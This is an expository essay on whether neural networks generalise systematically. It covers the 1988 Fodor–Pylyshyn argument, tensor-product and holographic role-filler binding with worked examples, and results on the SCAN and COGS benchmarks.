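# Systematic, Role-Based Generalisation in Neural Networks and Their Reliability in New Situations

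## Roles, fillers and the argument that networks cannot be systematic

"John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same three words but describe different situations. Anyone who understands the first sentence also understands the second, even when encountering it for the first time. Systematic generalisation is the broader ability to handle new combinations correctly because their parts, and the places those parts occupy, are familiar. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether artificial neural networks can have this ability. The question now matters in practice because people use these networks to write software and carry out instructions, and much of what they type combines words and ideas in ways that did not appear in the training data.

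A role is a position in a structure, and a filler is the item that occupies it. "John loves Mary" has one role for the person who loves and another for the person who is loved. John fills the first role in that sentence and the second in "Mary loves John". Binding means recording which filler occupies which role. An unordered list of words does not do this, since the list is the same for both sentences.

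Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. It is often named after the logician Gottlob Frege, but *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) points out that he never stated it. His former student Rudolf Carnap did, for artificial languages, and it became a hypothesis about what happens in speakers' heads only after Noam Chomsky's work on syntax. Systematicity is a dependence between abilities. Anyone who can understand that *a* stands in some relation to *b* can also understand that *b* stands in that relation to *a*. Productivity is the ability to understand and produce an unlimited range of sentences with finite means, for instance by repeatedly adding "and Jim loves Sue" to the end of a sentence. Machine-learning researchers usually test for productivity under the name "length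 generalisation".

### What a neural network does

A neural network consists of many simple units, each holding a number called its activation. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives the influence of unit *i* on unit *j* as the activation of *i* times the strength, or weight, of the connection between them. Unit *j* typically adds up these influences and applies a simple function to the sum, so its activation is aⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ). An ordered list of such numbers is a vector, and a network has vectors in place of words or sentences.

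Training sets a network's weights. A program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. What the network computes therefore depends on the examples. The training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs from which those examples are drawn. An input is out-of-distribution when it differs from them in a stated respect, such as containing a withheld combination or being longer. A network can also learn a shortcut, a regularity that gives right answers on the training distribution without the intended rule. For example, if John is the lover in every training sentence, a network can ignore word order and always answer "John" when asked who the lover is. It will be right on every training sentence but wrong on "Mary loves John".

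Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Information moves between tokens through attention. In this step, the network computes three further vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, converts the results into proportions that sum to one, and uses those proportions to mix the corresponding values into the token's own vector. The vector at "Mary" in "John loves Mary" can therefore carry information about "loves" and "John". Word order also affects the calculation. But the design has no separate places for the lover and the loved, so a transformer that distinguishes them has learned to do so.

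### The argument of 1988

In the 1980s, the use of neural networks as models of the mind was called connectionism. According to the rival classical view, thinking is the manipulation of symbols, much as in a conventional computer. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the classical view with roughly the following argument.

1. Mental abilities are systematic. Nobody can understand "John loves the girl" and yet be unable to understand "the girl loves John".
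2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Mental representations built from shared parts would explain it, provided that mental processes respond to the way the parts fit together.
4. Connectionist theories have no representations of that kind. They have nodes, and causal connections between nodes.
5. So connectionism leaves systematicity unexplained, and at the level of thought the mind is not a connectionist network.

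Fodor and Pylyshyn support the opening premise by contrasting a native speaker with the owner of a phrase book. The phrase book might teach someone to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers do not have such gaps. Understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, so thought is systematic too. Fodor and Pylyshyn are also willing to bet that animals share this property, so that a creature that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square. They rely heavily on such swaps for a tactical reason. A connectionist could answer arguments from productivity by saying that no finite brain has unlimited abilities, but it is much harder to deny that people who understand one sentence about John and the girl understand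 the other.

They call a mind with arbitrary gaps a punctate mind, and on the classical view such minds should be rare. In a classical machine the expression "P and Q" literally contains the expression "P", and a single operation derives "P" from any expression of the form "P and Q". Similarly, if the machine represents "John loves the girl" using parts for John, loving and the girl, together with a way of joining them, it already has what it needs to represent "the girl loves John". Each part must also contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. "Bucket" doesn't do this in "kicked the bucket", meaning "died", so understanding that phrase doesn't help with other sentences about buckets.

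A network can have one node labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", wired so that activity in the first excites the second. The network draws the right inference, but the first node has no parts corresponding to those of its label, and relabelling it would not change how the network runs. An engineer could as easily wire a network that infers P from "P and Q" but not from "P and Q and R", or one that handles one, three or five conjuncts but fails with two, four or six. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe, of a suggestion by the network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that dedicated nodes for words in roles do not help. If "John-as-agent" and "John-as-patient" are two unanalysed features, they are no more related to each other than either is to "has-a-handle". Such features record who loves whom in one sentence, but do not explain why anyone who can represent that sentence can also represent its reverse.

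Chater and Oaksford (1990) were early critics of the fourth premise. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, they rejected it outright, citing connectionists' many attempts to put structured representations into networks. If they are right, the two camps never disagreed about whether representations have structure, and the argument applies only to networks without structured representations.

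### "Cannot" and "need not"

People have used this argument to support two different conclusions. The stronger is that networks cannot behave systematically. The weaker is that they may do so, but nothing about being a network guarantees or explains it.

The 1988 text supports the weak version. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a classical machine, and that one could adopt a policy of never building a node for "aRb" without also building one for "bRa". They object that such a policy doesn't explain systematicity unless someone identifies the mechanism that enforces it in nature. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that the debate was never about whether a network could behave systematically. Still, the strong version often appears in print. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist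 Language Learning*, takes the thesis to be that networks "as they are commonly constructed and trained" are incapable of systematic thought and language. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, give both versions. They write in the abstract that Fodor and Pylyshyn posited that networks inherently lack the capacity, but a few pages later they write that a single network with compositional abilities would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn.

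One systematic network refutes the strong claim but is little evidence against the weak claim, since nobody doubted that such a network could exist. As Woydt and colleagues say, a training method that *reliably* produces the ability would be evidence against the weak claim. This is why claims for meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks to learn how to learn new ones, have drawn so much scrutiny.

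The weak claim is also open to objection, because classical systems don't strictly guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa with the reply that having representations built from parts does not entail being able to form all their rearrangements. Goodale and Mascarenhas show how easy it is to construct an exception. They start with a symbolic grammar in which any of the terms *a*, *b* and *c* may fill any of the three positions of a relation, then add a clause that lets only *a* come first. The resulting grammar is still fully symbolic, but it is punctate. They respond that this grammar is more complicated than the unrestricted one and would need a special reason, whereas the unrestricted grammar is systematic by default. That seems fair, but the contrast is then between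 systematicity that comes by default and systematicity that takes extra work, rather than between a guarantee and no guarantee.

The argument leaves out the effect of training. A network can be wired in any way, but training does not choose among the possible networks at random. It favours some weights over others, and if it reliably favoured systematic ones, it would be the kind of enforcing mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. They thought this unlikely because they regarded network learning as a refined way of recording which things occur together. Whether they were right is an empirical question, and the answer may well depend on the training data.

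### Dispensable, implemented or approximate

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) names three rival accounts of what happens to symbols if a network behaves systematically: eliminativism, implementationalism and limitivism.

An eliminativist holds that networks make symbols dispensable. On this view, rules, roles and constituents loosely describe a system that actually works numerically, and a finished theory will not need them. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the connectionist revival, came close to this view when they denied that recursion, the nesting of phrases inside phrases, is "of the essence of human computation". The success of large language models has given the view new appeal, since nobody built symbols into them. In the 1988 paper, "Eliminativist" has a different meaning: someone who denies that the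 mind has representations at all, which is not a position connectionists hold.

Fodor and Pylyshyn offered their opponents a fallback position called implementationalism. On this view, a network may succeed, but only by implementing a symbol system, and the explanation lies in the symbol system. They compare such a network to the VAX, a computer of the period. At one level of description, the VAX is also a web of elements passing excitation to one another, but explaining how it handles data requires describing it as a conventional computer. Some connectionists were content with this position. David Touretzky's BoltzCONS, for example, used a network to implement the stacks and lists of the programming language Lisp. For those who wanted a new theory of the mind, the position conceded too much, because the network would then matter to psychology only about as much as biochemistry does. *On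 being systematically connectionist* (1994) therefore states the challenge as explaining systematicity *without* merely implementing a classical architecture.

Smolensky held a third position, limitivism, in which the basic processes of the mind are numerical. A network settles on an output by satisfying many soft constraints at once, each of which can give way to others. At a coarse enough level of description, the result can look like the application of hard rules. A symbolic theory then describes it well, but only approximately, and the behaviour will depart from the theory in places. Symbolic theory is thus a limit of the numerical theory, rather as Newton's mechanics is a limit of more exact physics. Some contemporaries still read the article as an eliminativist manifesto. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that Smolensky did concede that systematicity follows almost automatically in a symbolic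 system and takes real ingenuity to get from a network. He proposed getting it with tensor products, a way of multiplying role vectors with filler vectors.

The two sides disagreed most sharply over whether a part stays the same when it appears in a different whole. Smolensky thought it need not. He suggested that subtracting the representation of a can without coffee from that of a can with coffee leaves a different representation of coffee than the same subtraction for a man with and without coffee. Such representations share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time, so a resemblance between meanings is not enough.

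Good performance is compatible with all of these positions, but evidence from inside a network might distinguish them. If eliminativism is correct, a search for roles and fillers should find none that affect the output. If implementationalism is correct, roles and fillers should account for the output completely. On Smolensky's view, they should account for most of it and leave errors that no symbolic rule predicts.

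### Hadley's three levels of novelty

Hadley, a computer scientist, made the dispute easier to test by asking how new a test sentence is. He defined three levels by comparing the positions of words in the test with their positions in training. The example of the weak level below comes from *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025), and the other two examples adapt it.

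| Level | Training sentences | Test sentence | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | John loves Mary. Jim loves John. Mary loves Jim. | Mary loves John. | Only the combination. "Mary" has already been a subject and "John" an object. |
| Quasi | The same three, plus: Jim knows that John loves Mary. | Jim knows that Mary loves John. | "Mary" as subject and "John" as object inside an embedded clause. Both have held those positions in simple sentences. |
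| Strong | John loves Mary. Jim loves John. John loves Jim. | Mary loves John. | "Mary" as subject, a position the word has never held anywhere. |

The weak and strong rows have the same test sentence and differ only in their training sentences, so a score on new sentences means little unless the reader knows what the training set contained. The 1992 version of strong systematicity does not require a network to handle embedded clauses, but the later version that Vegner and colleagues describe does. Vegner and colleagues also conjecture that weak systematicity does not imply productivity, because a sentence longer than any in training must put at least one word in a position it has not held before.

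Hadley argues that people reach the strong level early. His example is a girl at the zoo who asks what an otter is. Her mother points and says "this is an otter", and soon the girl remarks that this otter is chasing the other one, though she has never heard the word used as a subject.

The networks of the time did less than their builders supposed. Mark St. John and James McClelland had trained one to work out who did what to whom in simple sentences with ten nouns and ten verbs in active and passive forms, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 possible sentences. They trained it on 1,750 and kept back 250, of which it interpreted 97 per cent correctly. Hadley pointed out that any given noun occupies any given position in a tenth of the sentences, or 200. For a noun to be missing from a position throughout training, all 200 would have to be among the 250 kept back, which is hardly possible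 with a random split. The training sentences therefore almost certainly included every word in every position, so the result is evidence only of weak systematicity, which Hadley called no small feat.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

Even a perfect score at the strong level measures only a network's outputs. Vegner and colleagues distinguish two claims that the literature tends to conflate. Behavioural systematicity means that the network produces correct outputs on new combinations, by whatever mechanism. Representational systematicity means that the network's internal states encode the parts and their roles, and that the network uses those states to produce its outputs. Most benchmarks since 1988 have measured behaviour, although that year's argument was about representations.

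Goodale and Mascarenhas show that a system can behave systematically without representing the parts of sentences. Their example is a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles all of them, but it contains nothing that stands for *a*, for *b* or for the relation, and nothing in it explains why there are four entries rather than three. For a language this small, the table is probably the most efficient solution.

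Russin and colleagues describe a larger case from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty meanings and a rule for combining them, while another might know a hundred separate facts, and nobody could tell them apart using those hundred sentences alone. Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence, "Fz", and seeing whether the speaker then understands "Gz" and "Hz". The speaker who knows the rule should understand them, but the one who learned each sentence separately has no basis for doing so. This matters to anyone relying on a system in new situations, because a system can handle all the familiar material correctly and still have no means of extending what it knows.

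Better behavioural tests give stronger evidence about whether a network represents roles, but they cannot settle the question. Psychologists once credited certain animals with the concepts *same* and *different* because the animals matched pairs of identical shapes to other identical pairs. Vegner and colleagues recount later work which found that some were responding to the amount of variety in the display and did not need the relation. Errors are also inconclusive, because a network might encode roles correctly at one stage and lose the information at a later one, as a child may understand a question but be too distracted to answer it. Researchers therefore have to examine the network's internal states. The most direct way is a causal intervention, in which they edit an internal state, for example by swapping what they believe to be the fillers of two roles, and check whether the output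 changes as they predicted.

The same caution applies to the classical side, because Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred structured representations in people largely from what people can do. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) presents the classical hypothesis as a warning against speculating about inner structure without internal evidence.

Human behaviour is not perfectly systematic either. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are, with idioms the clearest exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed to "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but which almost nobody can follow. Classicists answer that nesting clauses in the middle of a sentence overloads memory but leaves the underlying knowledge intact. People easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which nests its clauses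 at the end instead. The classicists may be right, but a theorist who excuses human errors as lapses of performance should consider the same excuse for a network's errors.

Phillips and Halford argued in *Systematicity* (1997) that the debate depends on how systematic people are, which should be measured rather than assumed. Their psychological data strongly supported the view that people can generalise from structure alone. In simulations of the task, two widely used kinds of network did not generalise to the same degree, but networks based on tensor products did. A fair test therefore compares a network with people's measured performance on the same material. By that standard, a network falls short if it cannot tell "Mary loves John" from "John loves Mary", but not if it fails on a sentence nested three deep, because people fail on those too.

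## How a single vector can record who did what to whom

Suppose a network has one vector each for "cats", "chase" and "dogs". The simplest way to represent "cats chase dogs" is to add the three vectors. If cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1), the two nouns contribute (4, 3) to the sum. "Dogs chase cats" has the same sum because addition ignores order, so a later layer that receives only the sum cannot recover who is chasing whom.

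The binding problem is cognitive scientists' name for the difficulty of keeping track of what goes with what, which also arises outside sentences. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, describes a scene with a red circle and a blue triangle. If a network adds up the vectors for the colours and shapes, it gets the same total as for a red triangle and a blue circle. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed a general solution in research that began as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

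### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky's construction assigns a vector to every role and every filler. It binds a filler *f* to a role *r* by multiplying every component of *f* by every component of *r*. The result is a grid of numbers called the outer product or tensor product, f ⊗ r, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is fᵢrⱼ. A whole structure is represented by the sum of the grids for all its filler-role pairs, Σₖ fₖ ⊗ rₖ, where *k* indexes the pairs. A network can compute this sum with one "binding unit" for each combination of a filler unit and a role unit. Each binding unit multiplies the two activations and adds the product to its running total.

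Let subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), and leave out the verb, which would need a third role.

| Grid | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Sum: "cats chase dogs"** | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| dogs ⊗ subject | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| cats ⊗ object | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Sum: "dogs chase cats"** | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The two sentences now have different codes. Recovering a filler from a code is called unbinding. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", we take the dot product of each row with the subject vector, which means multiplying matching components and adding the results. The first row gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 and the second gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. Doing the same with the object vector gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

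This example is unusually simple because the grid has cats in its first column and dogs in its second. With role vectors like these, the tensor product amounts to a row of labelled slots, which many networks in the 1980s had. NETtalk, for example, learned to pronounce written English using seven separate groups of input units for seven consecutive letters. Smolensky wanted roles to be patterns spread over shared units, as fillers often were, which makes unbinding more complicated.

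### When roles overlap

If object is instead (0.6, 0.8) and everything else stays the same, the grid for dogs ⊗ object has rows (1.8, 2.4) and (0.6, 0.8), and the grid for the sentence has rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8). Unbinding with the subject vector gives (2.8, 2.6), which is cats plus 0.6 of dogs. Smolensky calls this unwanted contribution an intrusion. Its weight is the dot product of the two role vectors divided by the squared length of the one used for unbinding, here 0.6 / 1. The result is closer to dogs than to cats (a distance of about 1.6 against 1.9), so a system that picked the nearest known word would name the wrong subject.

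The remedy is to unbind instead with a vector whose dot product is 1 with subject and 0 with object. The first condition makes its first component 1. The second requires 0.6 + 0.8*b* = 0, where *b* is its second component, so *b* = −0.75. Applying (1, −0.75) to the rows gives 2.8 − 0.75×2.4 = 1 and 2.6 − 0.75×0.8 = 2, the exact components of cats. The corresponding vector for the object is (0, 1.25), which recovers dogs.

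Smolensky proved that such corrected vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Exact recovery therefore needs at least as many role units as roles in use. The correction also magnifies random errors in the grid. The vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so it makes these errors 25 per cent larger. If the two roles had a dot product of 0.99 instead of 0.6, the errors would become about seven times as large.

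When there are more roles than role units, the role vectors can't be linearly independent, so some intrusion is unavoidable, though it may be small. Smolensky considered role vectors of length 1 pointing in random directions in *N* dimensions and found that the average size of an intrusion is about √(2/(π(*N* − 1))), which is 0.08 for *N* = 100 and 0.008 for *N* = 10,000. By his estimate, the intrusions together match the strength of the correct filler at about 13 pairs for *N* = 100 and 126 for *N* = 10,000. He considered this estimate very conservative, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. Recovery gets gradually worse as pairs are added, whereas a system of slots works perfectly until all its slots are full.

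More dimensions do not help if the roles are too coarse. The codes for "cats chase dogs" and "foxes chase mice" add up to the same vector as the codes for "cats chase mice" and "foxes chase dogs", because both sums contain the same two subjects and the same two objects. Smolensky noticed this problem with pairs of letters and solved it by defining a letter's role by its neighbour. The equivalent here would be a role such as "chaser of dogs". The mathematics binds fillers to whatever roles it is given, so a person or a training process has to supply roles that suit the task.

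### The general form

The states of most networks are lists of numbers rather than grids, and a list may have an awkward length. A layer of 127 units, for instance, cannot hold any grid with more than one row and more than one column, because 127 is prime. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a more flexible version:

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here W is a matrix that turns the grid into a vector of the required length, and b is a vector added at the end. Both stay the same for every structure. They also allow for differences between networks, which might hold the same information with their units in a different order, or with the whole space rotated and stretched. A later layer could easily undo either change, so a code can be perfectly regular even if its individual numbers look meaningless to a person.

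W can lose information too. If it compresses a large grid into a short vector, different structures may get the same code or codes that are hard to tell apart.

### Three codes and an unseen pair

A network could also tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" without tensor products. It could have one vector for cats-as-subject, an unrelated one for cats-as-object, and so on, and add up the vectors for the words in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues call such a code atomic, because the vector for each filler-role pair has no parts. They contrast it with a code for fillers alone and with systematic binding, in which one rule combines any filler with any role.

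Suppose that "otter" appeared only as an object in a network's training data and that the network, like Hadley's girl at the zoo, must now handle it as a subject.

| Code | Vectors to learn for F fillers and R roles | For 10,000 nouns and 20 roles | Code for "otter" as subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillers only | F | 10,000 | Determined, but the same as for "otter" as object |
| Atomic pairs | F × R | 200,000 | Not determined |
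| Systematic binding | F + R | 10,020 | Determined by the vectors for "otter" and "subject" |

Systematic binding also needs W and b, but these do not grow with the vocabulary. McCoy and colleagues doubt that large language models use atomic codes, partly because of the number of vectors needed. This reason is weaker than it seems, because 200,000 vectors of 4,000 numbers each come to 800 million numbers, which a model with tens of billions of weights could hold. Finer distinctions between roles would increase that total.

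The difference matters more for pairs the network has never seen, such as otter-as-subject. Under an atomic code, nothing the network learns about otter-as-object constrains the vector for otter-as-subject. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw this defect in features like "John-as-agent". With systematic binding, the network learns the otter vector from sentences with otters as objects, and the subject vector from sentences with cats and dogs as subjects. The product of these two vectors represents otter-as-subject, so that representation is fixed before the network sees an otter as a subject.

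Even when the binding rule determines the code for a new combination, the rest of the network must be able to use that code. Suppose every filler and every role has its own unit. The outer product then has a 1 in one cell and zeros elsewhere, and the rule determines which cell represents otter-as-subject. But that cell was never active in training, so the weights leading out of it were never trained. Smolensky counts this as the "purely local" case of his scheme, and in practice it is little better than an atomic code. For later layers to benefit, the otter vector has to share components with the vectors for other animals, so that what the network has learned about cats and dogs as subjects also applies to otters.

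### Keeping the vector the same size

Tensor products grow quickly when structures are nested. Binding a filler of 100 components to a role of 100 produces a grid of 10,000, and using that grid as the filler of another role multiplies its size again. Representing sentences inside sentences requires this nesting. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) cites an estimate by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that five levels of embedding would take around ten million nodes, which he called "not impossible but not terribly plausible either".

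Plate avoided the growth with holographic reduced representations, which use circular convolution to bind two vectors of *n* components into another vector of *n* components. Component *j* of the result is Σₖ cₖxⱼ₋ₖ, with the subscripts wrapping round at *n*. This is the same as adding up the diagonals of the outer product. With the original roles, the grid for "cats chase dogs" has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). One diagonal adds up to 1 + 1 = 2 and the other to 3 + 2 = 5, so the code is (2, 5). The code for "dogs chase cats" is (5, 2).

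The two sentences still have different vectors, but two numbers cannot hold all the information that was in four. Plate's unbinding operation, circular correlation, gives (2, 5) for the subject of the first sentence instead of (1, 2), the vector for cats. He therefore adds a clean-up memory, which stores all the known items and returns the one most similar to the noisy result. Here it would correctly return cats, since (2, 5) points in nearly the same direction as (1, 2). With only two components, that is partly luck. The method relies on long random vectors, which are very unlikely to resemble one another by chance.

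Plate tested this on short sentences, using vectors with 512 components. The vectors for "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" were clearly different, with a dot product of 0.33, while those for "John saw the fish" and "John saw Mark" had a dot product of 0.71. When he extracted the agent of "Mark ate the fish", the result had a similarity of 0.62 to Mark and 0.47 to John. John scored so close to Mark because Plate had built the vectors for people from shared features. The margin was smaller in a nested sentence, "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", where extracting the eater in a single step gave 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for Paul, who is not in the sentence. Cleaning up the inner sentence first gives a less noisy answer but takes longer.

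Circular convolution gives the same result whichever order the two vectors are in, so "the agent of the object" and "the object of the agent" receive the same code. This can make the code for one seeing event nested inside another ambiguous. To avoid this, Plate suggested shuffling the components of the two vectors in different ways before convolving them.

Researchers call such schemes vector symbolic architectures. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, describe their two main operations. Bundling, usually a form of addition, produces a vector similar to each of the vectors combined, and binding two vectors produces one that resembles neither. In one family, every component of a basic vector is +1 or −1, and binding multiplies matching components. Multiplying a bound pair by its role again recovers the other vector exactly, because 1² and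 (−1)² both equal 1. When several pairs are bundled, only the other pairs add noise. According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major schemes are special cases of the general form above. Plate's, for example, is the case where W sums the diagonals.

The required vector length depends mostly on how much the vector must store. Plate found that storing *k* pairs, drawn from *m* possible items with a probability *q* of error, takes roughly 4.5(*k* + 0.7) ln(*m*/(30*q*⁴)) components. For 1,024 items and a one per cent chance of error, that is about 365 components for three pairs and 1,060 for ten. Vocabulary size matters much less because the required length grows only with its logarithm. Simulations in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) point to similar lengths for plain bundles, where telling 20 bundled vectors from 1,000 others took between 350 and 900 components. These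 figures assume random vectors. Plate warns that errors become more likely when items resemble one another, as words with related meanings presumably would in a trained network.

### What the construction proves

Smolensky's construction shows that networks can have structured representations. Vectors of ordinary activations can record which filler occupies which role, and simple arithmetic can recover that information exactly or almost exactly. The construction does not refute the weaker objection from 1988, that nothing about a network makes it use such representations, because in these examples a person chose the roles, the vectors and the rule for combining them.

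Smolensky wrote that the learning rules of the time did not seem powerful enough for a network to learn representations of language by itself, and he expected modellers to convert sentences into tensor products by hand. Most networks since then have had no step that computes an outer product, so they would have to learn another way to get the same result. Some seem to do so. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) and later work by McCoy and colleagues both report trained networks whose internal states closely fit the tensor product formula.

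Even a close fit would not guarantee the right code for a new filler-role pair. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, a method that learns one vector for each word and stores them in a table. Its vectors were reported to follow a kind of arithmetic, in which king minus man plus woman lands near queen. Later researchers have questioned that finding. But even if it holds, training would not have moved the vector for "queen" to the right place if the word had been missing from the text, however regular the other vectors were. Similarly, a network's codes could fit the formula for every pair it met in training, while its code for a new pair, such as "otter" as a subject, is arbitrary.

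## Benchmarks that put known words in new combinations

Researchers can test whether a network trained on sentences that use "otter" only as an object can handle it as a subject. They remove every example of certain combinations from the training data, leave the parts in other combinations, and score the trained network on the removed examples. Most also score it on an ordinary test, a random sample from the training distribution that wasn't used in training. A high score on the ordinary test and a low one on the removed combinations suggest that the network learned a shortcut.

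The method works only if the withheld combinations are absent from the training data, which is hard to guarantee for text that people wrote. Most of these benchmarks therefore use artificial data, in which a program generates every input and its correct answer from a small set of rules.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 English words. The task is to translate each command into a sequence of actions drawn from a set of six. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Walk", "run" and "look" can replace "jump" in any command, so anyone who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice".

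Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, the standard networks for language before transformers, which read a command one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs, with five training runs each, on several splits of the commands into training and test sets. The table gives the best design's accuracy on each split and the level of Hadley's scale to which Vegner and colleagues assign that split.

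| Split | Training | Test | Hadley's level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 per cent of all commands | The other 20 per cent | Weak | 99.8% |
| Length | 16,990 commands needing up to 22 actions | 3,920 commands needing 24 to 48 actions | At least quasi | 20.8% |
| New primitive: "turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and the other actions in all their combinations | "Turn left" in longer commands | Strong, without nesting | 90.3% |
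| New primitive: "jump" | "Jump" alone, and the other actions in all their combinations | "Jump" in longer commands | Strong, without nesting | 1.2% |

The random split is an easier test than it looks. A network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands still got about 93 per cent of the others right, and one trained on 2 per cent got about 54 per cent. But even in the 2 per cent condition, every test command without "and" or "after" had also occurred in training, eight times on average. The test commands were new mostly in how they paired familiar halves.

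On the length split, many of the errors, but not all, came from networks ending their output too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the output to the correct length, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent.

The networks did better on "turn left" than on "jump" because they had more practice at producing its action in sequences. LTURN is part of the answer to many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". Nothing in training pushed the vector for "jump" towards those for "walk" and "run", and the networks' internal states reflect this. The state for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to the state for "look" (1 means pointing in the same direction), while the closest match for "jump" scored 0.15.

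Lake and Baroni conceded that the network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining ones reached 38.3 per cent with 8 added commands, 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32. The network generalised gradually, not in the all-or-nothing way one would expect of a rule. Even the success with "turn left" was inconsistent, as one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

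Later work improved on these figures. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new combinations of familiar words, such as "jump around right", instead of a word learned only in isolation. It found considerably more generalisation, though it was still not systematic. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) substantially improved the "jump" result with a new architecture. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) reports that a network with built-in permutation equivariance had solved all the new-primitive splits. In such a network, swapping two verbs in a command always swaps the corresponding actions in the output. The length split took longer to solve. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google scored at least 99 per cent on every split, including length, by giving a large language model 14 worked examples and prompting it to break each command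 into smaller ones.

A perfect score on SCAN may not mean much, however. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the benchmark does not necessarily test strong generalisation, and Vegner and colleagues read it as showing that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well. The permutation-equivariant network has the desired answer built into its design, so its success is not evidence that training produces systematicity.

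### A hedgehog in a new role

Kim and Linzen wanted a test closer to English, so in COGS the input is an English sentence and the output is a logical form, a formal statement of who did what. The answer for "A hedgehog ate the cake" is:

\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The subscripts are word positions, counting from zero. So x₁ is a hedgehog and x₄ is the cake (the asterisk stands for "the"). x₂ is an eating event, with x₁ as its agent and x₄ as its theme, the thing acted on. The logical form explicitly shows which filler occupies which role.

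The word "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in the training set, but the test set uses it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The correct answer is \*baby(x₁); \*hedgehog(x₄); like.agent(x₂, x₁) AND like.theme(x₂, x₄). Eighteen of the 21 kinds of test item require what Kim and Linzen call lexical generalisation, in which a known word appears in a known structure where it has not appeared before. The other three require structural generalisation, in which the structure itself is new. One of them tests sentences like "The cake on the table burned" after training on sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", so a noun with a phrase attached to it is a subject for the first time. The other two nest clauses or phrases 3 to 12 deep after training on depths of 0 to 2.

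Vegner and colleagues count all 21 as tests of strong systematicity. Hadley's scale therefore cannot express the largest difference in the results.

Every network Kim and Linzen trained scored between 96 and 99 per cent on the ordinary test. On the new combinations, a small transformer averaged 35 per cent, and two kinds of recurrent network averaged 32 and 16 per cent. Accuracy was at or near zero on all three structural cases, so the transformer averaged about 41 per cent on the lexical cases. Making the transformer five times larger did not help. Increasing the training examples for each test word from one to 100 improved accuracy, but only on the lexical cases.

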